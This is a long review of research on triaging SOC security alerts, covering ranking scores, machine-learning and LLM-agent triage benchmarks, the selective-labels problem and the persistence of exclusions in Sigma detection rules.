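Uetz and colleagues used eight sets of alerts from five environments. Four were test networks where software imitated staff, for example by browsing the web. The fifth was a company that runs business software for its customers, where the researchers staged an attack during about a week of real activity on 44 servers. The eight sets therefore cover only five attacks, all simulated, and range in length from 11 minutes to 27 days.

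The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every true alert ranks above every false one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the reverse of a perfect ranking.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across datasets |
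|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rule level alone | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Accumulation, one-minute window | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Variety, one-hour window | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Rarity, one-day window | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Aperiodicity, one-day window | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| All five combined | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| All five combined, earlier alerts only | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The combination ranked alerts clearly better than severity did, and more consistently. On the company's data, severity did no better than chance, while the combination ranked the alerts almost perfectly. This is the most persuasive result because the harmless activity in that data was real.

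Testing weights on the same data used to choose them would overstate the method's performance, so the researchers scored each dataset with the average of the best weights for the other seven. Those seven still often included the same attack, because three environments supplied two datasets each, recorded by different tools. This overlap probably has little effect, since the averaged weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next.

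Rarity did badly because even a rare attack can produce thousands of identical alerts. In one dataset, 62 per cent of the alerts were harmless mail logins spread across the day, and 31 per cent were web server errors that the attack caused in two short bursts. Within those bursts the attack's alerts were common, so the module ranked them below the mail logins. The combination did about as well without rarity and aperiodicity, with an AUROC of 0.93.

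The choice of window also had large effects. On the 11-minute dataset, accumulation scored 0.79 with a one-minute window and 0.00 with a one-hour window. The longer window covered the whole recording, and the ranking was reversed.

The last row of the table matters most to a SOC that wants scores immediately. The centred window uses alerts from both before and after the event, so an hour-long window delays the final score by 30 minutes. When the score used only earlier alerts, the mean fell to 0.75, barely above severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call this drop manageable. The real-time version did worse than severity on four of the eight datasets, all of which last less than two hours and so provide little history. It matched or beat severity on the longer datasets. Still, a SOC that needs a score as soon as an alert appears should not expect 0.92.

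Attackers could also adapt by waiting longer than the window between steps, or by repeating a step at regular intervals so that it looks like a scheduled job. The researchers reply that one step often sets off several rules at once, which makes variety harder to avoid, and that the first occurrence of a repeated step would still look rare. Both replies are plausible, but the test did not include attackers who were trying to evade the score.

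### Where analysts stop reading

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the list, including parts that no one will read. The researchers chose it because SOCs differ in how far down the list their analysts read. At any particular SOC, though, analysts will see an attack only if it ranks above the point where they stop.

At the Illinois centre, nine staff could read at most 864 of about 13,764 alerts a day. Suppose exactly one of those alerts comes from a successful attack, which is close to the centre's average. If it ranks where an AUROC of 0.92 implies, 8 per cent of the false alerts, or 1,101, are above it, so it is number 1,102 in the queue and nobody reaches it. At an AUROC of 0.99, it would be about number 139, and the staff would reach it within an hour and a half.

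Average precision responds more strongly than AUROC does to false alerts at the top of the list. It is the mean of the precision at each true alert, where precision is the share of alerts up to and including that one that are true. With a single true alert, it is 1 divided by that alert's position. A list of 101 alerts with its only attack in ninth place has an AUROC of 0.92 and an average precision of 0.11. The Illinois list, with its attack at number 1,102, has the same AUROC but an average precision of 0.0009.

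The combined score in the Uetz test had a high mean average precision of 0.90, but true alerts were common in most of the data. They made up 98 per cent of one dataset and 81 per cent of another, and ranking the alerts at random would have scored about 0.35. Even the hardest dataset had one true alert in 209, compared with roughly one in 13,000 at Illinois.

On the hardest dataset, the top tenth of the list contained 43 of the 44 true alerts. Sorting by severity would have put about 29 there. On the 27-day dataset, the combination put 50 of the 51 true alerts in the top tenth, compared with about 8 for severity. These are big gains for a method that needs no training data and can score more than 35 million alerts a day on a desktop computer. On the hardest dataset, though, an analyst would still have had to read about 875 false alerts to find the 43 true ones.

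An analyst may need only one alert to recognise a break-in, and so may still detect an attack when one alert of 44 is missed. Counting alerts can therefore make a ranking look worse than it is when an attack triggers many of them. It can also make a ranking look better than it is, because many easy successes from one attack can outweigh the single failure from an attack that triggered only one alert.

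The test assumes that every alert takes equally long to read, and no analysts took part. It measures where alerts end up in a list, so any reduction in analysts' fatigue is inferred. Uetz and colleagues point out that people who distrust the ranking may keep checking low-priority alerts, and they call for studies with real analysts.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by its top alerts, up to the number that analysts can handle in a day, and comparing it with a ranking by severity alone. Canale used a similar measure, the share of attacks found before analysts had seen ten false positives in a day. In a simulated network modelled on Google's published designs, simple rules caught 73 per cent of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, the rules caught 1 per cent. Using the formula above to combine weak signals caught 49 per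 cent with a limit of ten a day.

That simulation had unusually complete logs. Canale also ran the same methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contain a staged intrusion. The methods found the intruders' activity within the budget only once. These records came from one source and lacked the tables that link users to devices. The contrast is a reason for caution about any result from a test network, including most of the Uetz data. In the simulation, the share of attacks found within the budget halved when the network grew tenfold.

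### The judgements inside a score

Uetz and colleagues left out the modifiers commonly used to raise the scores of important machines and users. They considered the choice of modifiers largely subjective, and researchers who know where the attack happened might pick ones that favour their method. That is a good reason to omit modifiers from a test, but a working SOC that omits them treats a spare laptop and a payroll server alike, which is also a judgement. Recorded alerts cannot show which modifier is right, because their labels record whether an alert came from an attack, not how much harm the attack could do.

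Deployed systems do use modifiers. In Elastic's *Entity risk scoring*, customers can label a machine or user from low to extreme impact, with default weights from 0.5 to 2. In one example, a user's five open alerts have a combined score of 36.16, and the label "extreme impact" raises it to 53.11, which moves the user from low to moderate risk. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, a 2026 paper, sets each person's warning threshold according to a "trust score". Such labels direct attention to where a break-in would do the most damage, but they also let an intruder do more before being noticed on machines and accounts that nobody thought important.

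By default, Elastic calculates risk scores from open and acknowledged alerts from the last 30 days, so an analyst who wrongly closes an alert also lowers the score of the machine it came from. The score also counts certain low-level alerts that Elastic hides from analysts by default. Splunk covers only the last seven days and averages five quantities, including the total risk, the highest single score and the number of findings. It warns customers not to change the search that calculates the score.

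Someone also has to decide how much each warning sign should count toward the score, usually with too few known attacks to learn from. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), a company's investigators ranked warning signs from "Somewhat Good" to "Extremely Bad", and a formula turned their rankings into scores.

Microsoft's priority score for Defender incidents shows how much such expert judgement can contribute. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how it works. It adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. The software breaks each incident into components, such as a severity level or a VIP user, and adds up a term for each:

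score = sum of (multiplier × rarity × frequency)

Rarity is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of incidents across Microsoft's customers in the past 30 days and n is the number of those incidents that contain the component. A customer's queue therefore depends partly on what is unusual at other organisations. Each repeat of a component within an incident adds less to its frequency score than the one before. In an incident of average size, a component that appears ten times counts 2.5 times as much as one that appears once, and further repeats can never make it count more than three times as much.

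The multiplier is a number from 0.1 to 2 that Microsoft's security researchers set by hand, mostly to reduce the effect of components they consider noise. Freitas and colleagues publish this range but not the values, which they describe as proprietary.

To test the score, expert reviewers went through the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing any ranking and chose the incidents that deserved attention first. On average, 92.8 per cent of the score's top ten matched the experts' choices, against 52.1 per cent for sorting by severity and 13.7 per cent for sorting by time. Without its hand-set multipliers, the score's average was 79.3 per cent. Unlike the Uetz data, these queues came from working organisations. But the test measures agreement with experts, not attacks found, and some of the gain may only show that experts think alike, because security researchers' judgement went into both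 the multipliers and the choices used to test the score.

Analysts can see which components added most to an incident's score, but not how much came from rarity and how much from a multiplier. Microsoft has built a way for customers to adjust the weights within limits, but has not enabled it. Analysts re-sorted the queue in only 2.6 per cent of 354,403 sessions after the launch.

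## Tests of models that learn from analysts or close alerts themselves

The scores described so far depend mostly on weights that people chose. A model can instead learn from a SOC's record of which alerts its analysts escalated and which they closed. Some of these models also close alerts without human review. A buyer of such a model needs to know how many alerts about real attacks it closes, and how anyone would discover those mistakes.

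### Imitating analysts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos uses to triage alerts for its customers. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, which at Sophos means notifying the customer of a possible threat.

The software first assigns each alert to a category, based on the rule that raised it or the alert's title. It then calculates how analysts have recently treated that category:

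investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts that analysts have dealt with

The model calculates the share of alerts of the same type that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both for the customer and across all customers. It also calculates rates for the accounts and machines named in the alert, and keeps the highest. Suppose analysts handled 100 of a customer's certutil alerts in the past month and investigated four. If three of those four were among the five alerts from the past day, the monthly rate is 4 per cent and the daily rate is 60 per cent. The model uses both rates, so it can react to a sudden change without retraining.

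A classifier built from many small decision trees combines these rates with other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, to produce a probability. AACT closes alerts below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts, whose verdicts then update the rates.

Turcotte and colleagues started with 1,202,868 alerts from six months. They removed the 728,834 that earlier automation had already closed, so that the model would not learn from its own output. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034. In tests on alerts newer than the training data, the model could close 34 per cent of the remaining alerts, including 1.5 per cent of those that analysts had investigated.

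In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61 per cent of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36 per cent. To estimate that rate, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that the model would have closed. It samples evenly across categories so that common alerts don't crowd out rare ones.

Even a rate of 1.36 per cent would mean about 2,200 wrongly closed alerts in a dataset with 162,000 investigated ones. Turcotte and colleagues put the loss at less than one alert per customer per week. They also found that in all but two cases the same incident had set off other alerts, which the model passed on to analysts.

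This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a working SOC that checks its own closures. But the researchers do not report how many closed alerts analysts checked, so it is hard to know how precise the 1.36 per cent is. The rate also measures disagreement with analysts, so if analysts habitually close a certain kind of real attack, a model that does the same will count as correct. Both missed incidents came from analysts' labelling errors, which the model had learned.

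The researchers seem to underestimate the risk of deliberate evasion. They consider it low because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough to fool analysts into closing the alerts. But an intruder only needs to pick a technique from a category that analysts already close almost every time. The rates for accounts and machines offer some protection, but only once analysts have investigated something else involving the same account or machine.

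### Learning when to ask

AACT closes any alert that falls below its threshold. In learning to defer, a second model decides which of the first model's judgements a person should check. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that keeps learning from the analyst's answers.

A group of four classifiers gives each alert a priority of critical, high, medium, low or normal, where normal means harmless. If the analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system reuses that judgement. Otherwise, the second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to the analyst, and receives a reward:

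- If the analyst corrects the priority, the reward is 9 for an alert that is really critical, 7 for high, 5 for medium, 3 for low and 1 for normal.
- If the analyst agrees with the classifiers, the reward is −5.
- If the model does not defer, the reward is 0.

Suppose the model suspects that an alert is really critical and that the classifiers have missed this, and let p be the chance that it is right. Deferring pays off on average if

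9p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 5/14, or about 36 per cent. For an alert that may really be harmless, the chance must exceed 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The rule therefore spends the analyst's time on possible missed attacks before possible false alarms.

When the model does not defer an alert, its reward is zero, even if the alert was critical and had the wrong priority, because nobody checked it. The model gets feedback on the classifiers' mistakes only when it defers, so it makes some of its choices at random. The share of random choices falls from 75 per cent at the start of the test to about 7 per cent by the end.

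The test simulated twelve weeks of work using two public datasets of network traffic. About 400 alerts arrived each hour, and one simulated analyst had 48 minutes of each hour to review them. This analyst never made a mistake because the program looked up the correct answer in the dataset.

On the first dataset, UNSW-NB15, the share of critical alerts with the right priority rose from 84 to 98 per cent. Deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour as the model learned. A simpler rule, which defers whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agree, reached only 86 per cent.

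On the second dataset, CICIDS2017, the reported improvement is even larger, from 62 to 100 per cent. But the 100 per cent covers only the 348 of 553 critical alerts that the deferral step reached before the analyst's time ran out. The system sorts alerts by the classifiers' priority before that step, so attacks that the classifiers labelled normal go to the end of the queue.

The published counts suggest that this matters a great deal. The classifiers misjudged about 208 of the 553 critical alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues broke down some of these errors, and the classifiers had called every alert in that portion normal. The deferral step missed 205 critical alerts, which may be largely the same ones. If so, the perfect score covers alerts that the classifiers had mostly got right already, and the share with the right priority across the whole test stayed at about 63 per cent.

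This problem did not arise in the first dataset because the classifiers usually misclassified critical alerts as high, which still put them near the front of the queue. A SOC that uses deferral to catch a model's mistakes should not use that model's score to choose which alerts to check first.

### Agents that investigate

A classifier classifies an alert using inputs its designers chose, while an agent built on a large language model can run its own searches in the SIEM, read the results and search again before giving a verdict.

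Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test of this called ALERT-BENCH. It replays four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert and a set of search tools, and must either dismiss the alert or escalate it. The sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. The researchers compared five ways of organising the agent's work:

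- Direct prompting allows up to three searches and then asks for a verdict.
- ReAct allows up to five searches and has the agent choose each one in light of the previous results.
- Self-consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine has the agent criticise and revise its own verdict.
- Chain-of-verification has the agent write checking questions, answer them and then revise its verdict.

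Direct prompting, the simplest of the five approaches, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40 per cent). Chain-of-verification dismissed 158 (70 per cent) while processing more than six times as much text. All five missed the same 26 alerts, but each of the other 199 was caught by at least one. The evidence was therefore usually available, and the result depended heavily on how the agent searched for and weighed it.

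Many missed attacks followed searches that found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found some. For direct prompting, the figures were 80 and 27.6 per cent. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong account or the wrong hour. But most alerts are harmless, so dismissing an alert after an empty search is usually right. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

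This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few other records may simply be harder to recognise. The evidence against self-review is more direct, because the researchers could compare verdicts before and after it. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Chain-of-verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own method, AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides or asks for more evidence. The third agent can dismiss an alert only with either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently thorough search.

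AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and caught 23 of the 26 that every other approach had missed. It wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. It cost about 11 cents an alert, roughly the same as chain-of-verification.

However, the attacks in this sample were easy to separate from harmless activity. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no alerts on harmless activity. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have outperformed AIDA, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. A model like AACT could have learned that filter from a few days of analysts' verdicts.

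Much of AIDA's gain may also come from better instructions rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 92.6 per cent of attacks, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the text. Its instructions include a warning that a lack of related events does not show that an alert is harmless. The researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The additional agents mainly reduced false alarms, raising precision from 91 to 98 per cent. AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario, but the recordings came from the same family of test networks.

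The study appeared in October 2026, but the main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so its failure rates are not those of current models. The choice of model matters. With AIDA's method, one small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1's results on the subset, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, caught only 9 per cent of attacks. Rerunning the benchmark could show whether newer models still infer too much from empty searches.

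### A different benchmark and an uncertain human baseline

A test by Amazon Web Services gave a much better result. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) used cloud environments to replay variations of 129 patterns from past incidents, producing 794 cases. Their agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the 475 attacks and correctly rejected 73.4 per cent of the 319 false positives.

The rejection rate ranged from 83 per cent for misconfigurations to 48 per cent for malicious files. The agent often couldn't determine what a file had done, because its logs recorded activity in the cloud account but not inside individual machines. Weighted by the number of cases, the rates for the four categories average about 69 per cent, which doesn't quite match the headline figure.

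Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts typically detect 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false positives. They cite "SOC operational data" for these ranges but don't say which centres or alerts it came from. No group of analysts worked through the 794 cases under the same conditions as the agent, so the result shows that the agent did well on this benchmark, but not that it outperformed people.

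Attacks made up 60 per cent of the SIR-Bench cases, whereas about one in 13,000 alerts at the Illinois centre came from a successful attack. If an agent wrongly escalated 27 per cent of that centre's 13,764 daily alerts, analysts would receive about 3,700 false alarms a day, more than four times what they can read. AIDA's rate of 1.2 per cent would produce about 160, at a cost of about $1,500 a day. These estimates are rough, especially the one based on SIR-Bench, because its designers deliberately made the harmless cases look suspicious. Still, the false-alarm rate matters even for an agent that catches nearly every attack.

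*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a system that divided the work among specialised agents with a single agent that had the same tools. The specialised agents had a lower false-positive rate, 14.2 per cent compared with 24.9 per cent, but their median time per alert was longer, at 152 seconds compared with 45.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's triage instructions, and accepted a final version only if it caught every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. On later alerts, the agent still caught every threat in three of four scenarios but missed about a fifth in the fourth. A perfect score on past alerts is weak evidence when few of them are threats. One set contained only eight threats, and catching all eight, even on fresh alerts, would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 31 per cent. As with AACT, the labels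 were analysts' past decisions.

### The missing-label problem

Unread alerts have no verdicts, which makes a ranking hard to test and also affects any model that learns from analysts' verdicts. Researchers in other fields call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, lending and content moderation.

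In a SOC, measured recall counts only the attacks that the SOC knows about. If these are all in alerts that analysts opened, then

true recall = measured recall × (attacks in opened alerts / all attacks).

If analysts opened the alerts for only half of the attacks, a measured recall of 100 per cent means a true recall of 50 per cent. The SOC can calculate measured recall from its records, but it needs another source of information to calculate true recall.

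Retraining can make this worse. A hypothetical SOC receives 1,000 alerts a month of each of three types, A, B and C, and each attack causes one alert. Analysts read every alert the model leaves open and never make a mistake. At the end of each month, the SOC retrains the model, which then closes alerts of any type in which analysts found attacks in fewer than 0.5 per cent of alerts.

| Month | Attacks in A, B and C | Types analysts read | Attacks found | Measured recall | True recall |
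|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 10, 2 | A, B, C | 32 of 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 2, after first retraining | 20, 4, 16 | A, B | 24 of 40 | 100% | 60% |
| 3, after second retraining | 20, 10, 20 | A | 20 of 50 | 100% | 40% |

In month 1, only 0.2 per cent of type C alerts are attacks, so the model starts closing type C. Intruders then use that method more, but no one reads the alerts, so the change does not appear in the next round of training data. When the share of attacks among type B alerts temporarily falls to 0.4 per cent, the model starts closing type B too. Analysts then no longer see type B alerts when the attacks return to their old level.

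A type of alert that drops out after one quiet month can't come back, because it gets no new verdicts and only those could raise its rate. Meanwhile, the SOC's figures look excellent, with analysts' workload down by two-thirds and measured recall still at 100 per cent.

Whether the SOC records unread alerts as harmless or leaves them out of the training data makes little difference here. Recording them as harmless gives the model false evidence that type C is safe, and leaving them out gives it no evidence that type C has become dangerous. Sophos removes AACT's own closures from the training data, which prevents the first error but not the second. AACT also sets a category's investigation rate to zero both when analysts have dealt with none of its alerts and when they have found them all harmless. Sophos's sampling matters because it continues to supply some verdicts.

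The example is deliberately severe. A real model can apply what it learns from one alert type to another, for instance when an investigated alert of type A involves the same account as an alert of type C. Intruders also tend to set off more than one alert. The problem is worst for an attack whose only alerts belong to types that the model has learned to close.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for analysts to read a random sample of closed alerts. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the general method, which gives every case some chance of being labelled and then weights each labelled case by one divided by that chance. If analysts read 5 per cent of closed alerts, each one they read counts as 20 alerts.

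In month 2 of the example, this means reading 50 alerts of type C, which takes about four hours at five minutes each. The chance of finding at least one of the 16 attacks is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent. If analysts find exactly one, the SOC would estimate that type C contained 20 attacks and that the model's recall was 24/44, or 55 per cent, which is close to the truth. If they find none, the estimate stays at 100 per cent, and if they find two, it drops to 38 per cent. A single month's sample is therefore too noisy to rely on. The SOC can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from new alert types and important machines, as long as every closed alert has some chance of being selected and the SOC records that chance.

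Statistical corrections that need no new labels take less work but depend on stronger assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that selectively labelled data cannot reveal a model's average error without further assumptions. The paper estimates the missing outcomes from labelled cases. This would work for alerts if unopened ones were like opened ones with the same recorded features. The SOC can't check that without opening some unopened alerts, and attackers have good reason to make it false.

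De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. They can fail for Type C, for example, because once analysts read none of its alerts, there are no labelled cases left to weight more heavily.

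De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. If experienced analysts have all closed a certain kind of alert, a SOC could treat their agreement as a label. Turcotte and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight in AACT to verdicts on which several analysts agree. Relying on agreement guards against one person's mistakes, but not against mistakes the whole team shares. It also requires that people have seen such alerts.

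Another approach, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), uses disagreement between decision-makers, since one person might label a case that another leaves unlabelled. If a SOC distributes similar alerts among analysts roughly at random, the findings of those who investigate more can show what the others miss. But this doesn't help when the same software closes an alert before any analyst sees it. A SOC could get a similar benefit by randomly varying the closure threshold between shifts, though analysts on some shifts would have more alerts to read.

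Labels can also come from outside the queue. At Sophos, customers report most of the alerts that analysts have labelled wrongly, and the company corrects the labels before the next training run. These reports require little work from the SOC, but they depend on a customer noticing a problem. If nobody opened the alert for an attack, the customer may not notice the attack until the damage is visible.

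## What the histories of detection rules show

A SOC can read a sample of closed alerts to find attacks that a model wrongly dismissed, but it cannot sample suppressed events, because they never become alerts. The rule change that suppressed them can still be traced if the rule's owners keep old versions. Most organisations keep their rules secret to avoid revealing what they can and cannot detect. The main public collection of Sigma rules is an exception, with more than 3,000 rules and a version history that goes back to December 2016.

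### How an exclusion gets into a rule

A Sigma rule describes the events it should catch in a block often named "selection". To make an exclusion, a maintainer adds a second block and changes the rule's condition to

selection and not filter.

The scheduled-task rule described earlier, Nasreddine Bencherchali's *Important Scheduled Task Deleted/Disabled* (2022), gained its exclusion for machine accounts four days after the rule's creation date. A comment beside the line attributes the exclusion to Microsoft Defender upgrades, but the file doesn't specify when to reconsider the exclusion.

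The version last modified in March 2023 narrows the exclusion to cases where a machine account deletes one of Defender's tasks, so the rule once again fires when such an account deletes a backup task.

Dhananjeyan and U explain why maintainers choose exclusions. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the harmless software that sets off a noisy rule. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, and may be impossible if the log record contains nothing that separates harmless use from an attack. Lowering the severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule gives up the detection. Adding an exclusion takes little work, and a complaint about noise makes it somebody's job. To remove one, a maintainer must find out why it was added, whether the software still behaves the same way and whether anything now depends on the exclusion, and no complaint prompts anyone to do that work.

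Adding exclusions also gets easier as a rule matures. Many older rules end with a condition such as "not 1 of filter_*", which covers every block whose name starts with "filter_", so a maintainer can add another block without editing the condition. If a block already lists harmless programs, the maintainer can exclude another program by adding its name to the list.

### Counting exclusions

Dhananjeyan and U studied 2,355 Sigma rules whose detection logic had changed at least once, with 8,234 such changes over nine years. For each change, their program compared three counts before and after: the conditions inside exclusions (E), the values listed in those conditions (V) and the conditions that select events (S). It classified the change as a suppression if

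(E rose, or E stayed the same and V rose) and S did not rise.

The requirement on S is there because maintainers sometimes widen a rule and add an exclusion to keep the wider version usable.

By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Some imbalance is inevitable, since maintainers can only withdraw exclusions that already exist. But the growth of the collection doesn't explain the increase in exclusions, because the average number per rule also grew, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. Only about one rule in five had any exclusions in April 2026.

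To check the program, one researcher classified 120 changes by hand but could not decide on 27 of them. The researcher agreed with 48 of the 58 decided changes that the program had labeled suppressions, a precision of 0.828. The estimated recall was 0.911, but it depends heavily on 13 decided cases from the 5,861 revisions in which the program found no change to the exclusions. None of the 13 was a miss, and a single miss would have lowered the estimated recall to about 0.70.

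Dhananjeyan and U describe three kinds of change that their program misreads, all of which make the imbalance look smaller than it is. The Defender rule suggests that the program may also err in the other direction. The rule's exclusion went from one condition to three, all of which must now hold, so the exclusion covers fewer events. But under the published definition, E rose and S did not, so this correction would count as another suppression.

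Maintainers' commit messages (the short notes saved with each change) support the overall findings. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 30.9 per cent of the messages that the researchers could match to a suppression, compared with 3.0 per cent of messages for changes that neither added nor withdrew exclusions.

### How long exclusions last

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) measured how quickly maintainers undo changes. When the next version of a Sigma rule restored the previous structure, it came a median of 114.5 hours later. That median doesn't cover changes that nobody undid. Counting the exclusions still in place would also be misleading, because maintainers have had little time to remove the recent ones.

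Dhananjeyan and U therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which follows each exclusion until someone removes it or the data end. Suppose maintainers add 100 exclusions and remove 10 within a year. Another 40 are a year old when the data end, which leaves 50 to follow through the second year. If maintainers remove 5 of those, 90 per cent survive each year, and the chance of lasting two years is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 per cent. Simply counting the 15 removals would give 85 per cent, because that treats the 40 newer exclusions as if they had survived the second year.

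Maintainers removed 203 of the 1,584 exclusions that the researchers could follow. About three-quarters of these removals came within the exclusion's first year. The researchers estimate that 89.9 per cent of exclusions last at least a year and 86.7 per cent at least three years.

They suggest that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the event that might have led someone to question it. This is plausible, but good exclusions would last too. Defender still needs upgrades, so a maintainer who reviewed that exclusion every year might keep it every time. The histories don't show whether someone checked an exclusion and kept it or everybody forgot about it.

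If maintainers paid attention to consequences, they might be quicker to revisit an exclusion on the only rule in the collection that covers a given attack technique. Dhananjeyan and U found that 63 of 71 such exclusions were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on rules whose technique other rules also covered. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), and they conclude that persistence does not depend on whether a rule has backup. But only eight exclusions in the smaller group had been removed. By a rough calculation from these counts, that group's removal rate could be anywhere from less than half to more than one and a half times the other group's. The comparison gives no sign that maintainers prioritise these exclusions, but it is too small to rule that out.

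The true figure could be lower than 86.7 per cent, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. Their program records a removal only when a rule's exclusion counts return to their level before the addition. If a maintainer swaps one exclusion for another, the counts stay the same and the first exclusion appears to survive. Their close reading of one rule shows the opposite problem, in which surviving exclusions appear to have been removed. Of the rule's 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force, and maintainers had only changed the spelling of the other three.

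### Rules that never settle

Exclusions are only one part of a rule, and its other parts may be growing. Long and Evans examined 6,859 rule histories, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from a collection that Splunk maintains. In each collection, about 56 per cent of the rules had at least one change to their detection logic. The researchers used GPT-5, a language model, to compare successive versions and infer the purpose of each change. It classified 41.3 per cent of the Sigma changes as expanding coverage, 30.2 per cent as reducing false positives and 12.0 per cent as doing both, and could not infer a purpose for the rest.

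Dhananjeyan and U showed that detection rules accumulate exclusions, but not that the rules "narrow over time", as they conclude. A rule can gain exclusions while maintainers also extend it to cover new variants of an attack.

Edits to many detection rules alternate between expanding coverage and reducing false positives. Long and Evans found this pattern in 29.8 per cent of the edited Sigma rules and 26.2 per cent of the edited Splunk rules. Among the rules that had changed direction at least twice, 58.4 per cent in Sigma and 74.2 per cent in Splunk's collection were still alternating when the data ended.

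One Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts using two events: an account is created, and an account is added to the administrators' group. A broad version of the rule fires on either event, and a narrower one requires both. Maintainers switched from broad to narrow and back in three successive versions, then tried a hybrid about 13 months later. Long and Evans suggest splitting the rule into two, with separate queues. Maintainers have little basis for a final choice without information about how each version performs in use.

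Maintainers also seem to respond faster to false positives than to gaps in coverage. In Sigma, successive changes to reduce false positives came a median of 32 days apart, compared with 125 days for successive expansions. Long and Evans think this is because false alarms show up soon after a rule goes into use, whereas expansions depend on someone discovering a new threat.

These results depend on how the model labelled the purpose of each change. The researchers checked that its labels were consistent with one another and that it had identified real changes to the rules, but they did not compare a large sample of the labels with human judgements. They also had no evidence of what the maintainers intended.

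### What SOCs look for in a rule

Interviews can show what people are trying to achieve when they change rules. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage rules for detecting attacks in network traffic, at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three mentioned false negatives as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response, where staff have to deal with the attacks that rules miss.

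At one security company, staff test new rules on the traffic of several of the largest customers. If a rule doesn't fire, they take this as a sign that it is well written and put it into use. An earlier rule from a vendor had overwhelmed the company's systems by treating an outdated but still common file-sharing protocol as malicious. The test protects analysts from such floods of alerts, but a rule that can never catch anything would also pass it.

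One interviewee would accept a 50 per cent false-positive rate from a rule for a sufficiently serious threat, but the organisations generally matched their rules to the number of alerts they could handle. At one, analysts could process about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number they received. A SOC that reads its whole queue may therefore have narrowed its rules to do so, and its alert count is a poor measure of how much it misses.

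The interviewees could see false positives every day, but Vermeer and colleagues found barely any process for using missed attacks to improve the rules. Six of the 17 wanted better documentation of rules, including a record of past changes. One complained of having no dashboard to show that "these people should be cleaning up their rules". Seven of the 17 worked for the same company, so the counts may not represent the industry, but the preference for rules that raise few alerts appeared in all nine organisations.

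### From public rules to a working SOC

Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations and do not run a SOC for any of them. Their decisions still spread widely, so an organisation can receive an exclusion for software it has never installed. The project lists Security Onion and IBM's QRadar among the products that use its rules. Security Onion, a monitoring platform, updates its rules automatically every day.

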